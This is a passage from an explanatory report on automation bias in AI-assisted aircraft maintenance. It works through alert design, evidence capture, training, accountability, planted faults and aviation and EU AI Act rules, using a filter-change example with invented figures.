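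On the filter job, the question "What does the leak test assume about the housing?" might remind a technician of the wire, but she could also answer it without looking at the housing.

### Alerts after the technician's own check

Radiologists have long used software that shows its findings only after they have read the images unaided. They then review the images with the AI's results. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this software a *second reader*, as opposed to a *concurrent reader*, which shows its findings during the reading. Many approved products are second readers. According to the article, they reduce missed findings, but concurrent reading is faster.

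Omission alerts could work the same way. The technician would record whether the seal was in place before she closed the housing, and whether the wire was in place before she started the leak test. The assistant would show what its camera had detected only after she had recorded her answer. Since it would never show an alert before then, she could not take the absence of one as reassurance.

The technician might still tap "fitted" without looking and rely on the alert to catch any mistake. Cymek's first inspectors did not slacken when they expected another person to check their work, but this may not hold when the check is an automated alert.

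Separate records of the two answers would also let a manager use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations, to estimate how many omissions both the technicians and the assistant missed. Suppose that in 10,000 filter jobs technicians report 160 omissions before seeing the assistant's verdict, the assistant detects 180, and 144 omissions are on both lists. The technicians found 144 of the assistant's 180, or 80%. If the two checks are independent, the technicians should also have found about 80% of all omissions, so their 160 implies a total of about 200. The two checks together found 196, so about four were missed.

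The estimate is too low when both checks miss the same omissions. If technicians caught only 30% of what the assistant missed, as in the earlier example of a wire behind a bracket, 154 omissions would be on both lists. The estimate would then be one remaining omission, when there were 14.

When a technician's answer differs from the AI's, the technician can abandon a correct answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) proposes to measure automation bias by counting the cases in which wrong AI advice overturns a correct first judgement. This is stricter than counting every wrong answer that matches the AI's. A later pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that participants gave AI advice more weight under time pressure, and suggests that this increases the harm from wrong advice.

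A sensible omission alert would therefore send the technician back to the housing instead of prompting her to revise her answer on the screen. Both original answers should stay in the log. If she had seen the wire and the camera had not detected it, a second look would resolve the disagreement in seconds.

### Evidence instead of a tick

Asking for evidence, such as a photograph, should expose omissions that a tick would hide. The rates in this example are all invented. At the earlier rate of one omission in 50 jobs, spread evenly over the five steps, 40 of 10,000 filter jobs would lack wire. If technicians who forgot the wire ticked the box nine times in ten, 36 of those jobs would have a complete record. If they had to photograph the wired housing instead, and only one in 20 could supply an acceptable picture, two would have a complete record. At 20 seconds each, the photographs would add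 56 hours over the 10,000 jobs, or about an hour and a half for each missing wire exposed.

The value of an entry as evidence depends on how hard it is to produce without doing the work:

| Entry | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Torque typed as 25 | The technician knows the approved figure | She had to know it to set the wrench |
| Torque sent by the wrench | Somebody pulled the wrench to that figure | It may have been on another housing, or one with no seal |
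| Batch number of the seal | She had the seal's packet in front of her | The seal may still be in the packet |
| Photograph of the wire | Some housing had wire at some time | It may be an old picture, or the wire may be slack |

None of these proves that the step was done properly. Typing the torque is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most technical, and software that rejects every value except 25 makes it weaker because people learn what to type. A pressure reading from the leak test would be better because the technician can't know it in advance. A photograph is better evidence if the software takes it live and the housing's serial number is in the frame.

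Having the assistant fill in a value for the technician to confirm can save time, but it may discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A pre-filled torque field creates this imbalance, since accepting the figure takes one tap and changing it takes several. An empty field adds a few seconds to every job, but the technician does the same work whether the assistant's figure is right or wrong.

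The most relevant test of evidence capture is still the nuclear plant experiment in which a barcode made operators walk to the tank. It suggests that requiring an entry may help mainly by making people go to the equipment. A technician who has to photograph the wire and the serial number together will probably notice if the wire is missing, even if nobody ever looks at the photo. If she takes the photo without looking, another person or a vision model has to check it, and the best model in the photograph tests described earlier correctly judged whether a bolt was present only 82% of the time.

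Demanding evidence at every step could also make the entries routine. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), which split an AI-assisted decision into visible steps, concludes that good judgement at the intermediate steps was critical to making this work. The filter card may work better with two photographs, each taken just before an omission would become hidden or dangerous, than with five.

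### Explanations, sources and stated uncertainty

An explanation can help a technician spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A technician can verify a torque setting of 25 newton metres at a glance if the assistant displays it beside the highlighted line of the manual, but the explanation "because this housing is aluminium" gives the technician nothing to check.

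According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations can increase people's reliance on a language model's answers, while displayed sources can help them reject wrong ones. In a question-answering experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people over-relied on the model less and were more confident in their own answers when the model listed sources.

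For maintenance, the assistant has to cite the approved page itself, and the display should include the engine type and revision date. A link to the wrong engine's procedure would not have helped the engineers in the G-POWN case.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) show how a recommendation can do harm that an accuracy score doesn't reveal. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation, some saw a recommendation with an explanation, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

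Benk and Miller separated people's ability to tell true themes from false ones (*d*′) from the amount of evidence they wanted before saying yes (*c*):

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of true themes that people accepted, *F* is the share of false ones they accepted, and *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Neither ability nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who had no AI. The estimated fall in *c* was 0.19 with a recommendation alone and 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation.

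Suppose a technician on the filter job accepts 84% of housings that have wire and 16% of those that don't. If *c* falls by 0.34 and her ability stays the same, she will accept 91% and 25%. With equal numbers of each kind of housing, her accuracy falls only from 84% to 83%, but the number of housings without wire that she accepts rises by more than half.

People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those with no AI. They took 48.5 seconds per question, compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation. On the filter job, this version of the assistant would show a close-up of the bracket and ask whether there was wire, without giving its own answer. The extra 20 seconds or so seems worthwhile on critical steps. Benk and Miller also report that participants who knew more about the task lowered their standard as much as the rest. That finding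 may not hold for licensed technicians, because the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles.

More detailed advice may simply persuade people to agree more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and different ways of breaking its advice into parts changed how often people followed it but not how well they told good advice from bad. For every percentage point they gained in following correct advice, they lost 0.88 points in rejecting wrong advice. Overall accuracy still improves at that rate because most of the advice is correct. But the change does net harm if following wrong advice is more than 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice (0.75 ÷ (0.25 × 0.88)). A wrong torque on an engine easily exceeds that threshold when rejecting correct advice means only half a minute with the manual. If the assistant were wrong only once in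 200 jobs, the threshold would rise to about 226 times, which an engine failure would presumably still exceed.

Fluent prose doesn't seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and that this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction with no explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface. The chat improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but users of both over-relied on the AI, and a chat version built on language-model agents made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that explanations give people an illusion of understanding. A technician who has had a pleasant chat about why a wire matters may feel that she has already dealt with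 it.

An assistant could also deliberately leave part of the work to the technician. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave 264 people route-finding problems and 210 people texts to correct, with suggested solutions, and found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance. For the filter job, the assistant would open the manual at the right line and let the technician read the number herself.

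*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the model expresses doubt when its answer may be wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often sound confident and cannot reliably express uncertainty. In the meal experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure had no significant advantage over a plain explanation.

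Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding when to interrupt the technician. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each decision, and adapted the display or workflow accordingly. This reduced over-trust without making people reject good advice. An assistant whose camera had lost sight of the bracket could ask the technician to check that job herself, without interrupting her on the others. It should at least display "not seen", because a blank screen looks the same whether or not the camera saw the wire. But the method fails when the model mistakenly detects the wire with high confidence, because the assistant then wouldn't request a check.

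### How readily to raise an alert

Lowering a detector's alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and people respond differently to the two kinds of error. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. They distinguished *compliance*, which is acting on an alert, from *reliance*, which is acting as if nothing is wrong when there is no alert. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, illustrates the distinction with a smoke detector. People comply with it if they leave when it sounds, and rely on it if they stay because it hasn't.

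Participants complied more with the aid that missed conflicts and relied more on the one that raised false alarms. This makes sense because when an aid often raises false alarms, its alerts are uninformative but its silence is fairly informative. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. According to Yamani's slides, trust accounted for some of the effect on compliance but not for the effect on reliance, so a trust questionnaire could miss a change in how people respond when the aid is silent.

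With a sensitive detector, the technician on the filter job would therefore learn to ignore warnings and to feel safe when there were none. The table shows the first problem for 10,000 jobs with 50,000 steps and 200 omissions. The shares of alerts she acts on are guesses.

| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share acted on | Omissions corrected after an alert |
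|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 5% | 190 | 2,490 | 60% | 114 |
| Strict | 30% | 0.2% | 140 | 100 | 95% | 133 |

The strict setting leads to more corrected omissions even though it detects fewer. The sensitive setting leads to more corrections only if the technician acts on more than 70% of its alerts.

A miss-prone aid made participants more careful about its silence because they found out about the misses, which Jackson and colleagues had deliberately made as noticeable as the false alarms. That benefit may not carry over to a hangar, where a technician discovers a false alarm as soon as she looks at the wire but may never discover a miss. She would then comply with a strict detector's alarms without becoming any warier of its silence. The error rates in the experiment were also very high, around 30%, as Yamani acknowledges.

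False alarms can mislead people as well as annoy them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced doctors rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. A new technician might similarly replace a sound wire because the tablet flagged it, and could make a mistake during the unnecessary repair.

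Poor alerts may also damage trust in the rest of the tablet. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones at once and found that an unreliable drone reduced their trust in, and use of, a perfectly reliable one. Lee and See had described the opposite result for independent controllers. Functions that share a screen probably look less independent than two drones do, so bad wire detection could make technicians less willing to rely on a torque display that is always right. Making the manual's text look clearly different from the camera-based estimates might limit this effect.

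One alert threshold for the whole card makes little sense. The seal step should have a sensitive setting, because a false alarm before the housing closes takes only a glance to check, while a missed seal stays hidden afterward. A stricter setting would suit a step that remains visible until the final inspection, since fewer false alarms would keep the technician more willing to check the alerts that matter more.

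### The measures compared

| Measure | Who was tested | Effect | Directness for maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, three designs pooled | 199 online participants choosing ingredients (Buçinca and colleagues) | Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 64% to 48% | Low to moderate: they could see the AI's mistake, but had no equipment or trade skill |
| Deciding first | 298 online participants predicting students' results (Spillner and colleagues) | Over-reliance rose | Low: a forecast, with nothing to inspect |
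| Questions about the AI's plan | 214 online participants reviewing written work (Ghosh and colleagues) | No significant change from having no questions | Low |
| Alerts only after one's own check | Radiologists using second readers | Fewer missed findings, with no figure given | Moderate: skilled staff looking for visible faults |
| Scan before continuing | Ten nuclear plant staff (Le Blanc and Oxstrand) | Fewer uncorrected errors, on marginal evidence | High for the task, but the software never failed |
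| Photograph or measured value | Nobody, in the studies described here | Inferred from how hard the entry is to fake | None yet |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 290 online participants solving word puzzles (Benk and Miller) | Standard of evidence held steady; about 20 seconds slower | Low |
| Displayed sources | People answering questions with a language model | Less over-reliance | Moderate: resembles looking up a figure in the manual |
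| Explanations in prose or chat | Users of AI decision aids, including He and colleagues' chat interface | More trust, with clear over-reliance | Moderate for assistants that answer questions |
| Stated uncertainty | Language-model users; participants in the meal experiment | Less reliance in the first group, no clear gain in the second | Low |
| Stricter or more sensitive alerts | 68 people monitoring drones (Jackson and colleagues) | False alarms weakened responses to alerts; misses weakened acceptance of silence | Low to moderate: the misses were easy to notice |

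## Training, accountability and independent inspection

An organisation can also prepare technicians for an assistant's failures before they meet one at work. Telling them that it sometimes fails is easy but may not be enough. The students in Skitka's flying task already knew that their aid could fail, yet when it gave a directive that the other instruments contradicted, they followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

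### Telling trainees about failures and showing them some

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a Berlin experiment that compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failures. In it, 24 engineering students trained on a life-support simulation like the one described earlier, first by hand and then with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter went through the results with them afterwards so that they knew about both.

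The test had 14 faults. The aid failed to announce the tenth and the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Warned and shown two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
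| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The first difference in overlooked faults is large, but the percentages seem to represent only 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The training also improved only one kind of checking. Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the system more while the aid was silent, but they verified its diagnoses no more thoroughly and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses verified later ones more carefully but did not look at the system more while the aid was silent.

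Trainees on the filter job would therefore need to see the assistant both give a wrong torque value and fail to flag a missing wire, because seeing one kind of error may not make them careful about the other.

More checking doesn't always prevent a wrong decision. On earlier faults, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about one in five of those who followed it had opened every reading needed to disprove it. Trainers should therefore record what trainees decide as well as what they open. In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow another, so the right kind of experience can improve decisions too.

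The students who had only received a warning caught up after overlooking one fault. But in the simulation, a neglected fault pushed the cabin's readings far out of range, which presumably made it obvious. Most maintenance errors don't produce such a clear sign, so training has to give people the experience of overlooking a fault.

Nobody knows how long the benefit would last, because the students took the test on the same day as the training. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one missed omission in 500 jobs, a technician who changed one filter a day would have her first missed omission after about two working years on average. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin result is compatible with that, because the training reduced one type of error without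 eliminating it.

### Assigned and felt accountability

Holding technicians accountable for mistakes may not make them check more. *Automation bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested accountability with pilots of aircraft that have electronic displays. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or gave misleading information. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. When the researchers later reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more.

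The correlation between how accountable pilots feel and how much they check does not show that managers can increase checking by making people feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and say that they feel responsible, and pilots who have just checked thoroughly may describe themselves as responsible because of it. Either would produce the correlation even if feeling accountable had no effect on checking.

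Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 technicians are careful and check 90% of their jobs, while the other 60 check 50%. If 32 of the careful technicians and 18 of the others say they feel accountable, those 50 will check about 76% of their jobs on average, and the remaining 50 about 56%. If a manager then persuaded all 100 to say they felt accountable, the number of checks would not increase.

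Imposing accountability had no effect, but that doesn't prove it never works. Pilots already answer for the aircraft, so an experimenter's demands may have added little. The same is probably true of licensed technicians, who sign for their work.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) conclude more confidently, from six role-play experiments with 1,370 participants, that weak accountability for monitoring AI output is the primary driver of complacency. In the first experiment, participants played marketing staff and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothes shop, two of which contradicted the client's information. Some participants were told to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager. The rest were told that they needed to do only basic verification and that no manager would review the posts.

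These instructions differed in both how much checking they asked for and who would be held accountable for it. People who check less after reading that basic verification is enough may simply be following instructions.

A bigger weakness is that the analysis seems to use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt rather than their randomly assigned instructions, which brings back the problem with the pilots. Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept wrong output. But the remaining direct link between felt accountability and accepting wrong output was not significant for any of the four wrong outputs in the first three experiments. The table adds the direct path to the indirect one through complacency. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of accepting wrong output for a one-point drop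 in felt accountability, and the sum is approximate.

| Wrong AI output | Through complacency | Direct | Sum | Odds of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop open at all hours | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 19% higher |
| Free shipping on every order | 0.14 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 13% lower |
| Customers praised the colours (160 retail workers) | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 3% higher |
| Online-only car offer also valid in store | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 20% higher |

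How accountable the retail workers felt made almost no difference overall to whether they accepted the error, and their part in the study was the closest to participants' real jobs. Le and Kunz's data fit the idea that people who feel less accountable also say they check less, but are poor evidence that assigning accountability would have stopped the errors.

In the last experiment, some participants were told that their employer would judge them by results, and others that it would judge them by whether they followed the procedure. In the second group only, complacency predicted a tendency to accept wrong output. Le and Kunz recommend emphasising results, although doing so did not significantly change the average tendency to accept it. If a maintenance employer judges technicians by whether the flight is safe, a technician who leaves out the wire will usually appear to have done well. The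 state of the housing at sign-off is a better measure, because an inspector can see it the same day.

Cymek's work on social loafing offers better support for a narrower measure, giving technicians feedback on their individual performance. The research compared assigned conditions and measured behaviour, and people who shared a task kept up their checking when they expected such feedback. This is different from blame, which can discourage reporting. A technician who expects punishment for forgetting a wire has a reason to fit it quietly when she discovers the omission, without mentioning that the assistant had shown it as fitted. Her employer then loses one of the few chances to learn how often the assistant misses omissions.

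### Planted faults

Technicians can get feedback on how well they check an AI assistant's instructions only if there are errors to catch, and real errors are too rare. Airport screeners have the same problem because they seldom see a real bomb. Airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts X-ray images of weapons and explosives into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item and learn immediately whether it was a planted image. The software records which planted images they catch and which they miss.

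Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from 728 screeners at a European airport, where 1.2 million planted images appeared in 2.9% of bags. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

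Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise those they have seen before, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. A maintenance organisation that always removed the same wire to test its technicians could likewise be measuring how well they remembered the test.

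Planted faults could help by making failures less rare. On the filter job, planting a fault in 3% of jobs would raise the rate of failures a technician could meet from one in 500 jobs to about one in 31. Planted faults would also provide an estimate of *k*, the chance that she finds what the assistant has missed.

They would say much less about individual technicians. Buser and colleagues measure *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Averaged over the four years, it took 125 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *m* times as long, its new reliability is:

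*mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If a technician meets ten planted faults in a year, *m* is 10/125, or 0.08, and the reliability falls to about 0.16. Differences between technicians' scores would be mostly luck, so rewarding or disciplining anyone for them would be unfair. The results would still be useful for assessing the workforce as a whole. If 50 technicians met ten faults each and found 80% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 3.5 percentage points.

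A planted weapon exists only on the screen, so it is harmless. Once the screener has found it, the software removes it and the screener examines the real bag. Removing a wire from an engine, however, creates a real fault. Suppose an organisation plants 300 such faults in 10,000 jobs and fails to correct one in 100 of them. Three aircraft would leave with faults that the test had created. In the earlier model, only four would leave with undetected omissions when the better assistant and the technician both checked.

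It would be safer to plant the fault in the display. The assistant could show the wire as fitted before the technician reached that step, then reveal the false entry before she could start the leak test, whether or not she had noticed it. The software would have to block sign-off until she confirmed the state of the housing, and someone outside the job would need a list of the false entries in case the tablet failed halfway. Wrong instructions, such as a deliberately false torque value, are less suitable for live work because the cards must match the approved manual. They belong on a training rig or a retired engine.

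Even a well-protected test could mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. A technician who has just found a planted error may also relax and overlook a real one on the same housing. She might also mistake a real error for a test and not report it. Airports run covert tests as well, partly to keep screeners expecting real threats. The nearest equivalent in maintenance would be an unannounced exercise on a training engine with a part missing.

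### Practice without the assistant

Regular work without the assistant might preserve the skill of checking, which the Polish colonoscopy study suggests can decline. *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), a report from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), recommends something similar for mechanics on highly automated aircraft. It draws on workshops with 43 maintenance instructors and interviews with 12 licensed mechanics, six from the airline KLM and six from the Dutch armed forces. The mechanics liked and trusted automated troubleshooting, but said it sometimes lacked the right answer when several things had happened on the aircraft at once.

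NLR recommends that trainees work through unexpected faults without the complete documentation, so that they have to reason about how the system works, and that refresher training include the same exercises. The advice is based on interviews and earlier research, and NLR did not test whether it reduced errors. It applies only to the classroom or a training rig. On a live aircraft, a technician working without the assistant would still follow the approved manual.

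Complex mental skills probably need more practice than complex manual ones, since research reviewed by NLR indicates that they fade faster. A technician may therefore remember how to twist locking wire long after she has lost the habit of working out whether an unfamiliar housing needs it. Mentally rehearsing a task also slows the loss and costs less than real practice, but is less effective.

There is little evidence on how often technicians need such practice. In Poland, detection fell within three months of the AI's introduction. If the AI caused the decline, an annual refresher would come too late to prevent a similar one.

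Scheduled practice on live jobs adds risk, which the filter model can estimate. Suppose technicians do 500 of 10,000 jobs without the assistant, and this keeps them detecting 80% of omissions unaided, not the 63% used earlier to illustrate a loss of skill. The risk of an undetected omission is 0.004 per job for a skilled technician working alone, and 0.002 when the assistant detects 90% of omissions and the technician doesn't check its work. The 500 practice jobs would therefore add one undetected omission on average.

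Practice helps when the assistant is unexpectedly unavailable, lowering the risk on each such job from 0.0074 to 0.004. It gives a net benefit once there are more than about 294 of these jobs (1 ÷ 0.0034), or roughly 3% of all jobs. An organisation with reliable tablets would do better to practise on a rig.

Alternatively, the assistant could keep recording during practice jobs with its screen off. Just before the housing is closed, and again before sign-off, it would report what it had recorded. The technician would have to do her own checking, and the aircraft would keep most of the assistant's protection. She would know that the assistant was still recording, though, so the practice might be less demanding than unaided work.

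### What the rules require

Aviation law supplements technicians' vigilance with inspections. US airline rules require each airline to designate *required inspection items*, which must include at least the work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. The inspector must have the right certificate, training and authorisation. The rules also prevent the maintenance crew, including its supervisors, from overruling the inspector.

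European rules require maintenance organisations to use an error-capturing method after any critical maintenance task, meaning one in which a mistake could directly endanger the flight. The standard method is independent inspection. EASA's guidance also allows the person who did the work to reinspect it if circumstances are unforeseen and no second qualified person is available. This exception makes errors from over-reliance harder to catch, because a technician who believed the assistant the first time may consult the same record when she reinspects.

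Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since it did not stop Skitka's students from following wrong directives. The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, as appropriate to the situation.

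Using a procedure assistant on aircraft doesn't by itself make it high-risk under the EU AI Act, which largely leaves the aviation products it covers to aviation law. But the Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, which might include some tools at nuclear plants, and software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. An assistant that only displayed the filter card might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but it could come under them if it also scored technicians on planted faults.

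The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An organisation should confirm which date applies before planning around it.

### Whether an assistant can be the second check

The US rule requires the inspector to be an authorised person, so an AI assistant cannot fill that role. The European wording is looser, since an "error-capturing method" could in principle involve software, but the existing guidance describes inspections by people, and an authorised person still has to sign for the work. An organisation that wanted to replace a human inspector with a camera would have to persuade its regulator that the camera caught errors at least as well as the inspector did.

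Regulators have so far said more about making AI trustworthy than about letting it carry out inspections. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety warns against treating AI like a person and keeps responsibility with the people who build and use it. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation, including systems that assist people or work alongside them. Neither document authorises software to replace an inspector.

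If the assistant that tracked the filter job then inspects it from the same footage, it will probably repeat its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, an inspector who caught half of the remaining omissions would cut them from four in 10,000 jobs to two. A second run of the same model on the same video might leave all four, even though the record would show an extra check.

A different system could do better if it used different evidence, for example by examining a new photograph of the wire without access to the job's history. To replace the inspector without increasing risk, it would have to catch at least half of the omissions that the assistant and the technician had both missed. Its average detection rate would not show whether it could do this, because those omissions are likely to be the hardest to see. A maintenance organisation could first use it alongside the human inspector and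 compare their findings over several thousand jobs.

The assistant can also make a human inspection worse if a screen of completed steps reassures the inspector, as the mechanic's experience did in the Beechcraft case. The inspector should therefore examine the housing and record a verdict before opening the assistant's log.

The timing of an inspection matters as much as its independence. An inspector who arrives at the end of the filter job can see the wire but not the seal. A hold point before step 3, like those in nuclear procedures, would let somebody check the seal while it is still visible. This requires a second visit, so an organisation might reserve hold points for steps that the assistant's camera often fails to capture and that nobody can check later.
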